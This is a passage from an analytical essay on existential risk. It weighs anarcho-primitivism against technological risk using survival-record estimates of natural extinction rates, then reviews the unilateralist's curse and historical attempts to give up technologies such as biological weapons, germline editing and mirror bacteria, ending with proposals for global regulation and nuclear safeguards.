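Hanson replies that most large competitors do spend a lot to prepare for rare disasters. He adds that the world economy has never shrunk by half in centuries of global connections, and that a total collapse would take at least thirty halvings. He also argues that if global connections were the danger, dividing the world into a dozen mostly isolated regions would be better than destroying civilization.

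The economic record is weaker evidence of safety than Hanson suggests. States have had nuclear weapons for only about eighty of the years it covers, and a catastrophe could happen without a long series of recessions. But Kaczynski claimed that extinction was nearly certain, and neither the record nor the lack of any sign of alien civilizations supports a claim that strong. A commenter on Hanson's post objected that Kaczynski was really worried about technology making people no longer human. That was one of his worries, but the passages Hanson quotes are about survival.

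If extinction is nearly certain under industrial society, almost any alternative is safer. If the chance is closer to Ord's estimate of one in six, the answer depends on how dangerous the alternative would be.

### The original affluent society

Primitivists who argue from well-being rely heavily on the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who in 1966 described hunter-gatherers as "the original affluent society". He argued that people can satisfy their wants either by producing a lot or by wanting little, and that foragers chose to want little. A family that moves camp every few weeks has no use for possessions it would have to carry. Part of his evidence came from Richard Lee's fieldwork among the !Kung of the Kalahari, whose adults spent only about 15 hours a week getting food.

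Later evidence makes this picture much less attractive. The 15 hours left out toolmaking and housework, and when Lee included them, the total came to more than 40. In the forager societies anthropologists have studied, roughly 40 to 50% of children died before adulthood, compared with about 4% worldwide today. The killings Lee recorded among the !Kung also imply a homicide rate several times the present world average. Anthropologists still disagree about how common war was among early foragers, partly because many of the groups they studied had already been in contact with farmers, traders or colonial armies.

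Foragers look better when compared with early farmers. Verdoux, who argues that progress is largely an illusion, relies on Mark Cohen's *Health and the Rise of Civilization* (1989). Cohen used skeletons, the study of disease and observations of living foragers to argue that health declined after people took up farming. He thought European city-dwellers between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-nourished and shortest-lived people in history. If Cohen is right, the health evidence gives Zerzan some support, but it counts against Kaczynski, who would have sent most people back to lives like those of preindustrial peasants, without modern medicine or whatever advantages foragers had.

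None of this shows that foragers were in danger of extinction. A population can persist even if nearly half its children die, as long as women have enough children.

### How dangerous is nature?

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the natural extinction risk from how long humans have already survived. This method accounts for hazards that nobody has discovered, which would be left out by adding up the known risks from asteroids, volcanoes and so on.

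They assume that the chance of extinction, μ, is the same every year. The chance of surviving for t years is then

P(survival) = e^(−μt).

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 200,000 years ago. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" therefore concludes that the true risk is almost certainly lower. If the risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the paper concludes with modest confidence that the true risk is below this figure too.

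A longer record of survival lowers the upper limit on the risk. A fossil from Morocco, about 315,000 years old, may also be of a modern human, which would reduce the second figure to 1 in 137,000. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years, which implies a risk below 1 in 870,000. That figure is less directly relevant because every other species in the genus has died out, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think modern humans probably drove some of them to extinction.

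An obvious objection to this method is that only survivors can examine the record, so it will look reassuring however dangerous the world was. If science took a long time to develop, anyone able to count fossils would have to come from a species that was lucky enough to survive that long.

The authors tested this objection with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. In the simplest, the species has the same small chance of this each year. Suppose it would take a million years on average, but the species also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction each year. Most such species die out before they develop science, and the few that succeed do so unusually early, after about a thousand years. Their histories would be short, so a long history is still evidence of low risk. In this model, the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two.

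The bias becomes severe only if early science is practically impossible. For example, if science always took 200,000 years, every scientific species would have a record at least that long, so the record's length would be no evidence about the risk. The authors find this implausible, since some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The timing therefore varied a good deal, although making art requires much less scientific knowledge than dating fossils.

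Other evidence, less open to this bias, gives similar results. Most estimated extinction rates for mammals are below one species in a million per year, and the highest is below two. The typical hominin species lasted between 600,000 and a million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million. The only hazard that occurs more often than the limits allow is a volcanic eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres, which one estimate puts at every 17,000 years. But people in South Africa apparently thrived through a much larger eruption 74,000 years ago, so the smaller ones probably don't threaten humanity.

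The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or diminished. They may be too low for industrial society, where aircraft can spread a natural disease around the world in days and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. They fit a primitive world better, because its inhabitants would live more like the people whose survival record the limits are based on, though they would inherit a damaged environment and have to relearn how to live in it.

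Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-caused risks are probably larger than natural ones. They point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on annual natural risk. By that comparison, the primitivists are right that most of the present danger is human-caused.

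### Over what period is primitivism safer?

A low annual risk can still exceed a high one-off risk if people live with it for long enough. The following comparison is only an illustration. It takes Ord's one in six as the risk from technology and asks how long natural risk would take to add up to the same amount. The answer is

t = −ln(5/6) / μ ≈ 0.182 / μ.

The cumulative natural risk reaches one in six after about 15,900 years if the annual risk is 1 in 87,000, or after about 2,550 years if it is 1 in 14,000.

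Over longer periods, the safety of technology depends on whether its danger ever passes. Humanity might go through a single dangerous transition and then be safe (a step risk), or it might face the same danger every century (a state risk).

| Period | Primitive life, 1 in 87,000 a year | Primitive life, 1 in 14,000 a year | Technology, one dangerous transition | Technology, danger recurs every century |
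|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.1% | 0.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 1,000 years | 1.1% | 6.9% | 16.7% | 84% |
| 10,000 years | 11% | 51% | 16.7% | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 years | 68% | 99.9% | 16.7% | nearly 100% |

If there is a single transition, primitive life is safer at first and more dangerous after 2,550 or 15,900 years, depending on the natural rate. If the danger recurs every century, primitive life is safer over any period.

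The natural rates are upper bounds, so the true crossing point may be much later. At 1 in 870,000 a year, the limit from the record of the whole genus, it would come after about 159,000 years. A lower estimate of technological risk would make it earlier. If the superforecasters' median of 1% for extinction by 2100 is treated as the risk of a single transition, natural risk of 1 in 87,000 a year would add up to the same amount in about 870 years. The comparison also slightly overstates technological risk relative to natural risk, because Ord's figure covers more than extinction and the natural rates do not.

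A technological society could be safer than a primitive one without being perfectly safe. At the 1-in-87,000 rate, it would have to reduce its risk of catastrophe to below about 1 in 870 per century, which is less than a hundredth of Ord's estimate for the next hundred years. People who expect a technological society to achieve this have a good reason to reject primitivism on grounds of survival, while others have a reason to take primitivism more seriously than most writers do.

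But the table begins with people already living a primitive life, and assumes that they stay there.

### How could eight billion people get there?

Before farming, the world probably had between one and ten million people. It now has more than eight billion, so even if foraging could support ten million, fewer than one person in 800 could live that way. Kaczynski's version would leave more people alive, because farmers without modern industry fed about a billion people in 1800, but that is only about one in eight of the people alive today.

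Kaczynski admitted that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, since the world could not feed everyone without advanced technology. He answered that freedom and dignity matter more than long life, and that a later collapse might be worse. Most of those who died would never have agreed to that trade. Counting only people now alive, a one-in-six chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of about 1.4 billion lives, while a sudden return to foraging would certainly kill nearly all of them.

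In theory, the population could fall to ten million peacefully. If women had one child each on average, each generation would be about half the size of the last, and the decline would take about ten generations, or 250 to 300 years. Society would need its farms, factories and power stations until near the end, so people would still face the dangers of technology. If the risk of catastrophe from those dangers were one in six per century, it would be 42% over 300 years. No government could keep such a policy going for three centuries without strictly controlling family life.

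A quick collapse has dangers beyond starvation, because nuclear warheads and laboratory stocks of dangerous pathogens would remain while the institutions guarding them fell apart. Some people would probably still survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

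Verdoux rejects primitivism because of the suffering the transition would cause, which he calls morally repugnant. That is a sufficient reason to reject it, but it doesn't establish his larger claim that every alternative to developing advanced technology would make human self-destruction more likely. The transition could cause terrible suffering and still leave a few million people who are in little danger of extinction.

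### Would people stay there?

Farming began independently in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes, all within roughly the last 12,000 years. People tended useful plants, grew more dependent on them, and eventually had too many people to feed any other way, without ever planning to found civilizations. A common explanation for why farming did not begin earlier is that the ice-age climate was too unstable. If that is correct, a return to foraging in today's climate could last for a much shorter time than foraging did originally.

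Nobody in Zerzan's world could prevent people from farming. A worldwide ban on planting would need inspectors, communications and some way to overrule people who wanted to grow wheat, and an organisation with all of these would be a state. Land feeds many more people when it is cultivated, so farmers would soon outnumber the foragers around them, and a single lasting failure to enforce the ban anywhere would be enough to end it.

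Kaczynski's world already has farming, so the danger is that industry would return. He had some grounds for thinking this would take a long time. When the Roman Empire fell apart, village craftsmen could still build water wheels, but the aqueducts fell into disrepair and road-building techniques were lost. He argued that industrial technology depends even more on large organisations, and that once it had been lost for a generation or so, it would take centuries to rebuild. There is also less coal and ore near the surface than there was in 1750, although survivors would have a lot of scrap metal and perhaps some books.

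Industrialisation has started from scratch only once, in Britain, and every other country learned from an earlier example. Nobody can tell from one case whether that start was likely or a fluke. Kaczynski did not claim that industry would never return. He wrote that it was useless to worry about events 500 or 1,000 years away, and that the people of that time would have to deal with them.

That answer may satisfy someone concerned with freedom in the next few centuries, but it undermines the argument from extinction. Suppose that industry returned after 5,000 years and humanity then faced the transition it had avoided, with its one-in-six risk of catastrophe. If the natural risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 21%, compared with 16.7% for going through the transition now. Billions of people would have died, and the species would be slightly less safe.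 The delay would help only if the later society handled the transition better, and a society that had lost most of its history and science might well handle it worse.

### Asteroids and other natural hazards

A society without advanced technology could not build the telescopes needed to see an asteroid on course for Earth, let alone deflect it. NASA's DART mission showed that people might one day be able to do so. In September 2022, it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one, and shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour. This was the first time people had measurably changed the path of a natural object in space.

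This is a real loss, but it should not be added to the natural risk in the table. Those figures come from people who had no defence against asteroids, so they already include the danger of living without one. DART instead improves the outlook for a technological society after its dangerous period, and the single-transition column already puts the risk after that period at zero, which is rather generous.

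The protection also matters little over the periods people usually plan for. An asteroid at least five kilometres across hits Earth about once every six million years, according to a figure cited by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Even if every such impact caused extinction, the risk over the next thousand years would be only about 1 in 6,000. Nobody has tested a way to deflect an asteroid that large, and Dimorphos was tiny by comparison. Nobody can yet prevent the great lava floods either. A technological society could store food and perhaps grow it without sunlight, which would help after many kinds of disaster, but it would have to prepare in advance.

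People in a primitive society would suffer far more from disease than people do now, but they would not necessarily be more likely to die out from it. They would have no vaccines or antibiotics, but they would live in small, scattered groups, so an infection that killed one group might never reach the next.

Over millions of years, natural hazards would almost certainly end a species that could do nothing about them. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that without technology, the chance of avoiding existential risks would be nil. He was right on a long enough timescale, so anyone who wants humanity to last as long as possible has to accept some advanced technology eventually.

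### Would permanent primitivism be a catastrophe?

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation, so a world that could never recover advanced technology would seem to qualify. Successful primitivism would then be the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent, and making it more stable would make it worse.

Verdoux also objects that the definition takes a transhumanist future for granted, and his objection carries some weight because he favours transhumanism himself. A primitivist who thinks technology makes people less free can answer that a world of foragers would fulfil human potential, and that the real catastrophe was the start of farming. Calculating the risk of extinction cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ about what fulfils human potential.

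Someone can reject primitivism without wanting a posthuman future. A population of ten million foragers that lasted 15,900 years would live a total of about 160 billion person-years, roughly as many as the present population will live in the next two decades. Anyone who prefers the foragers' world for the sake of survival has to care much more about how long the species lasts than about how many people get to live.

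## Have societies managed to give up a technology?

Kurzweil and More told Joy that a ban on a dangerous technology would fail because somebody would ignore it. If they are right, it hardly matters whether a ban would be wise. Governments and scientists have tried to give up particular technologies several times, and the results can be used to test this claim.

### Why restraint might be futile

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that progress in one field makes work in others easier. Even if a government refuses to fund a line of research, instruments and theory will keep improving for other reasons until a tiny effort is enough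 to finish the neglected work. On this view, a ban can only delay a technology. The conjecture would be false if people permanently gave up an important capability they could have developed, while research in general continued.

The conjecture is hard to test because it has no deadline, so even a ban that lasted five hundred years wouldn't refute it. It also concerns only what people are able to do. Bostrom points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it, so the conjecture could be true even if everyone knew how to build a terrible weapon and nobody built one.

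According to the argument from rivalry, competition gives people a motive to go ahead with a technology. Suppose that two states could each develop a new weapon, and that both would be safer if neither did. Each would gain an advantage by continuing if the other held back, and would need the weapon if the other continued. Each therefore continues, whatever it expects its rival to do. Companies can be in the same position with a profitable product. More's objection that a partial ban restrains only responsible people also comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists it among the reasons people give for not trying to slow progress.

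States could escape the problem by agreement, but only if each thinks the terms are fair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international agency. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. One lesson collected in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) is that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

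Rivalry depends on what people believe about their rivals, and those beliefs may be wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

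### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even if nobody is selfish or afraid of a rival. When any one of several actors can carry out a project that affects everyone, and each relies on its own estimate of whether the project is good, the most optimistic actor decides for all of them. This is called the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few would do little harm, released some, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

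If each of N actors has the same chance p of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten actors each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. It would be 27% with three actors and 96% with thirty. To lower the risk for the group of ten to 10%, each actor would have to reduce its chance of error to about 1%.

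The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If ten laboratories all relied on the same flawed safety study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one went ahead would be 10%. Real groups share some of their evidence and assumptions, so the true figure usually lies between 10% and the figure for fully independent groups.

Voting would remove most of the danger, because at the same rate of independent error, the chance that at least six of the ten actors would be wrong is about 1 in 7,000. But a vote doesn't restrain an actor that intends to ignore the result. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a method that requires no communication, in which each actor asks what it should believe if all the others have looked at the project and declined. In one of their models, projects are as likely to be good as bad, and an actor's errors are typically as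 large as the differences between projects. An actor that knows three others could do the same thing should then go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation better than neutral. As *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* emphasises, the curse therefore affects only groups that fail to allow for it.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks institutions often prevent the harm. For example, a chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug can safely pass it on, because later trials are meant to find any side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies, where no such trials exist yet. Engineered pathogens can fall into all three categories.

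The historical record seems to support the people who went ahead. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks often started what later generations regarded as progress, and that a rule of deferring to the majority might have stopped them. Under such a rule, Daniel Ellsberg would probably never have leaked the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. It is a fair reason not to require a majority's permission for every new idea, but a weak reason to accept a risk of extinction, because no historical record could contain a failure that killed everyone.

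### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States had been developing since the Second World War. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited future research to defence. The announcement did not cover toxins, the poisons that living things produce, but he added them in February 1970 after comments from Congress. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits that change to the biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government.

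Nixon gave up biological weapons even though secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a large scale, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. A likelier motive than doubt about their effectiveness was fear that poor countries would adopt them as a "poor man's atomic bomb", which made it useful to suggest that they had little military value. Critics were also attacking Nixon for the use of herbicides in Vietnam. The sacrifice was modest, because the United States kept its nuclear weapons and, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*, Nixon's order also kept a chemical weapons programme to deter other countries from using theirs.

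The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It commits every member to give up biological weapons. Nearly every state has joined, but the treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, largely through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. They thought they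 were still competing with an American programme, which had in fact ended.

Diplomats spent several years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that the US government was worried about its defensive research and about confidential business information. Joy had predicted this kind of resistance from companies. The rejection is also the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since one party can block an agreement that needs everyone's consent.

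For almost twenty years, the treaty failed completely to catch cheats. The United States still kept to its renunciation, which counts against the argument that rivalry stops states from giving up a technology. When it learned how much the Soviet Union had done, it did not rebuild its own biological arsenal, because it could deter an attack by other means. The treaty also seems to have made the weapons shameful, since no state now claims the right to have them. The American government says that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes.

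### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Biologists sometimes alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, usually to learn which natural strains pose a threat. After two laboratories did this with bird flu, influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. It exempted several projects after review, and ended the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a system for reviewing proposals individually.

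Officials could enforce the pause easily because they controlled the money. For the same reason, it did not bind anyone with private or foreign funding.

President Trump began another pause in May 2025, after years of argument about whether covid-19 had come from a laboratory. His executive order ended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in China, Iran and certain other countries, and suspended it elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. They missed the 120-day deadline for doing so. Violators could lose federal grants for up to five years under the order, which also required officials to find a way to limit privately funded work. The earlier pause had not covered such work.

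These pauses stopped experiments, but they depended on recent accidents and on who was in office. They are also a poor test of lasting restraint, since the government always intended to let some of the research resume.

### Editing the human germline

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the person born can pass the change to their children. Dozens of countries had forbidden it by 2015. That year, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to proceed without broad public agreement and better evidence of safety. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to protect them from HIV. A third child was born the next year.

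Many laboratories could have done the same, and almost all had judged it too risky. One scientist disagreed and went ahead, as one would expect from the unilateralist's curse. Nobody was monitoring clinics closely enough to stop him. Several foreign scientists knew about his plans but did not raise the alarm publicly.

Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. No births from edited embryos have been confirmed since. Grace counts this as a case of many countries passing up an advantage without a formal agreement. But the advantage was small, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money to develop embryo editing, while several scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium.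 If editing becomes safe enough to offer benefits that screening cannot, restraint will be much harder to maintain.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that the country then gave them up and returned to the sword for more than two centuries. He attributed this partly to the warrior class, whose status depended on swordsmanship. The story is popular because it appears to show a society abandoning a military technology it had mastered.

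Much of the story that Japan gave up guns is wrong, or at least exaggerated. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, allowed only licensed makers to manufacture guns and required people to register them, but never abolished guns. Lords kept them in their armouries, and villagers had many for hunting and for scaring animals away from crops. The Japanese largely gave up war, along with most of the effort to improve their weapons. Peace at home and distance from foreign enemies made this possible. Soon after American warships arrived in 1853, Japan began to buy and build modern weapons. Its history is therefore better evidence of how rivalry affects weapons development than of whether a ban can work.

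### Mirror life

Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in December 2024 had wanted to make them. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. The group thought that making one would take at least another decade. They called on both researchers and funders to halt the work unless strong new evidence showed that mirror bacteria would be safe.

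Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and no treaty specifically forbids it. The restraint depends on scientists and funders, who have continued to discuss it at international meetings. They agree more readily about the finished organism than about the steps towards it, and they disagree about whether to stop before building a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that cells use to make proteins. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so researchers have reason to keep improving ways to make them.

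Bostrom's conjecture implies that a voluntary halt to work on mirror bacteria may not last. Almost nobody could break the halt now, but other research into artificial cells will make the bacteria easier to create, so it may fail in twenty years.

| Case | What people gave up | Main reasons | How anyone checked | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons | An entire class of weapon | Fear of their spread, protests, other deterrents | Domestic orders and oversight | Since 1969 |
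| Biological Weapons Convention | The same weapons, worldwide | Fear of attack, moral disgust | No inspectors | Since 1975, with a huge Soviet violation |
| Research on more dangerous pathogens | Federal funding for some experiments | Laboratory accidents, risk of a pandemic | Control of grants | 2014–2017, then a new pause from 2025 |
| Heritable genome editing | Births from edited embryos | Safety, ethics | National laws, professional pressure | Broken in 2018, no confirmed births since 2019 |
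| Firearms in Japan | Mainly their use in war | Peace, control of weapons, perhaps status | Licences and registration | About two centuries, but never a full ban |
| Mirror bacteria | Attempts to create them | Possible global catastrophe | Voluntary statements, funders' choices | Since 2024 |

### Collections of abandoned technologies

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has gathered a much longer list. In an online comment, he put it at about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he describes the physicist Edward Teller's plan, never carried out, for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons meant to scatter radioactive dust. By his count, states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned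 most of them.

Not every case on Maas's list is an example of restraint. The flying shuttle, for instance, arrived thousands of years later than it could have simply because nobody had thought of it. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but weak batteries surely contributed. He acknowledges that motives are hard to separate, and that governments dropped some projects because they looked too expensive or unlikely to work. But he finds that fear of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure did matter in a few cases.

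Grace focuses on technologies she thinks would have been valuable. American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her list also includes nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. She argues that people overestimate the economic pressure to develop technologies. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacteria were killing about 300,000 Americans a year and nobody was trying to slow the work. She adds that there is no profit in a machine that its makers expect to destroy them. Someone might still build it by mistake, so the unilateralist's curse still applies.

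The research group AI Impacts, where Grace works, has studied three cases in more detail. Its table, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, puts the possible benefit of geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming) at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It gives a similar total for human challenge trials during the covid-19 pandemic, in which researchers would have infected volunteers to test vaccines sooner. It puts the loss for countries that resisted nuclear power at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives.

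AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* finds that social norms were powerful in all three cases, especially when regulators enforced them. Regulators are blamed if they approve something harmful and get little credit if they approve something good, so they tend to refuse. Scientists had great influence while a field was young. The number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years after the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo against discussing it. Restrictions could also reinforce themselves. Because of opposition to nuclear power, companies built fewer plants and had less chance to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high cost became another reason not to build.

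These examples show that people can resist large incentives, but not that they resist the right technologies. Nuclear power and challenge trials would probably have saved lives. The public treated the Chernobyl disaster as a reason to abolish reactors, but it was at least as good a reason to design them better.

### What the collections miss

Restraint may be more common than the historical record shows, because abandoned technologies leave few traces. If an engineer proposes a weapon and her manager turns it down, historians may never hear of it. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) covers 91 abandoned AI systems from a public database of incidents. Developers had abandoned 85% of them after putting them into use and only 5% at the proposal stage. They surely drop far more ideas at the proposal stage than the 5% figure reflects, but such decisions rarely make the news.

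The known cases are also biased in the opposite direction. Many of the technologies would have brought little profit to the people who gave them up, so they were easy to refuse. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own examples. An earlier vaccine, for instance, might have been worth trillions to the world, but a drug company would have received only a small part of that.

Collections of cases show that people have sometimes given up a valuable technology, but they don't show how often restraint succeeds, because of how researchers choose the cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, for example, looks for situations in which someone gave up substantial value because of harm to others, and it finds them by brainstorming, reading and asking for suggestions. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works, but estimating how often it succeeds would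 also require a matching list of the times when people saw the danger and went ahead, which nobody has made.

### When restraint lasts

Restraint has lasted longest where people lost little by holding back. The United States had other weapons, most couples could use embryo screening, and the Tokugawa shoguns had no foreign war to fight. Maas makes the related point that governments find it easier to cancel projects that take many years and produce nothing to sell along the way. Building a mirror bacterium fits this description fairly well, but developing a general method for designing useful organisms does not.

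It also helps to act early. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier for regulators than stopping the spread of an existing one, because the designs and skills don't exist yet and the benefits are still unclear. At that stage, few actors are capable of breaking a ban, which reduces the unilateralist's curse, and few careers depend on the work. For example, American microbiologists began a moratorium on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, in 1974, while the field was small. The moratorium held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975, so it did not have to last for decades.

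Almost none of these cases involved strict inspection. Laws, funding rules and the disapproval of colleagues were enough to restrain people who cared about their careers or reputations. They did not restrain the Soviet Union, which wanted military power and could hide its laboratories among ordinary ones. They did not stop He Jiankui either, though they probably discouraged imitators. Norms work best on people with something to lose and little to gain from breaking them. Nothing in these cases suggests that norms will be enough when a rival can gain a decisive advantage by cheating.

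How well a restriction must work depends on the danger. Two badly run nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that prevents most of them removes most of the risk. One birth from an edited embryo harms few people, and the ban can be restored afterwards. But a single release of a self-spreading organism could be irreversible, so even one violation in fifty years might make a ban a failure. Of the cases here, only mirror life clearly poses this kind of danger, and the restraint on it is less than two years old.

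## What would selective regulation need in order to work?

In 2007 the sociologist James Hughes proposed selective global regulation as an alternative to Joy's plan to give up whole fields of research. Hughes, a transhumanist, agreed with Joy about the dangers but disagreed that anyone could ban the technologies.

### Hughes's global regulator

Hughes argued that governments have never managed to ban nuclear or biological technology completely, because people also want the electricity and medicines they provide. Like other critics of Joy, he thought a ban would also hamper defence, such as work on vaccines and detectors for smallpox, anthrax and Ebola. He added that nature is dangerous too, and that the biology used to make new weapons also helps fight diseases such as SARS and bird flu.

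These are good reasons not to ban a whole field, but they are much weaker against a narrow ban such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which still allows vaccine research.

Hughes had little faith in voluntary codes or national laws either. The advisory board on risky biology that the American government created in 2004 covered only federally funded laboratories. The Codex Alimentarius, an international body that sets food standards, issued voluntary guidelines, and campaigners complained that it consulted companies far more than public health groups. The United Nations Security Council had ordered every state to keep weapons technology away from terrorists, but Hughes thought most countries did not change their own rules to comply with such agreements.

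He therefore wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories, watch for dangerous work and punish violators, with penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Satellites would scan for the heat of runaway nanomachines, and reviewers would remove dangerous details from scientific papers before publication. A tax on the companies that profit from these technologies would pay for research into defences. He insisted that all this be in place before the first disaster.

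Hughes's regulator would need countries to accept inspections as well as prohibitions, and the history he tells is not encouraging. The United States and Russia refused to accept inspections "anytime, anywhere" even in the nuclear treaties they made with each other in the early 1990s. Hughes also writes, wrongly, that the United States withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. It left the talks on a protocol that would have added inspections, but it is still a party to the treaty. A country can therefore accept a prohibition for decades while refusing to let foreigners check that it is obeying.

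Hughes answered that politics can change suddenly, as it did when the Soviet Union collapsed. That is true, but it is no reason to expect this particular change, and nothing like his regulator exists nearly twenty years after he wrote.

### What a regulator has to be able to do

A regulator must control access to something dangerous projects require, distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, find out who is doing the forbidden work, and punish violations severely enough to deter them. A weakness in any of these can make the others ineffective. For example, inspectors who can enter every laboratory achieve little if weapons work looks the same as vaccine work.

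Punishment works by changing what cheats expect to gain. Suppose that cheating is worth G, that inspectors catch a fraction q of the cheats, and that a cheat loses F if caught. Cheating pays on average unless

qF > G.

If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain to deter cheating. A government can fine a company that much. But no penalty will deter a state that believes it needs a weapon to survive, or a person who expects to die in an attack. Against them, the regulator has to rely on controlling access and finding the work in time to stop it.

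### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear weapons are unusually easy to regulate because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity equal to the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000, and concludes that energy is not what has made the weapons so expensive. If bombs needed nothing scarcer than electricity, regulators would have no comparable point of control.

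The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have made full use of that scarcity. It drew on a report by an American committee, which had concluded that inspectors alone could not police national nuclear industries because the peaceful and military stages were too similar. The committee wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. A government that dug its own mine or built its own plant would then break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added that no country should be able to veto a punishment.

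This plan was a clever answer to the dual-use problem, because inspectors would no longer have to guess anyone's intentions. But it required governments to hand over an entire industry, and the Soviet Union would not agree. Most of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured plans of this kind, but by then they had little influence.

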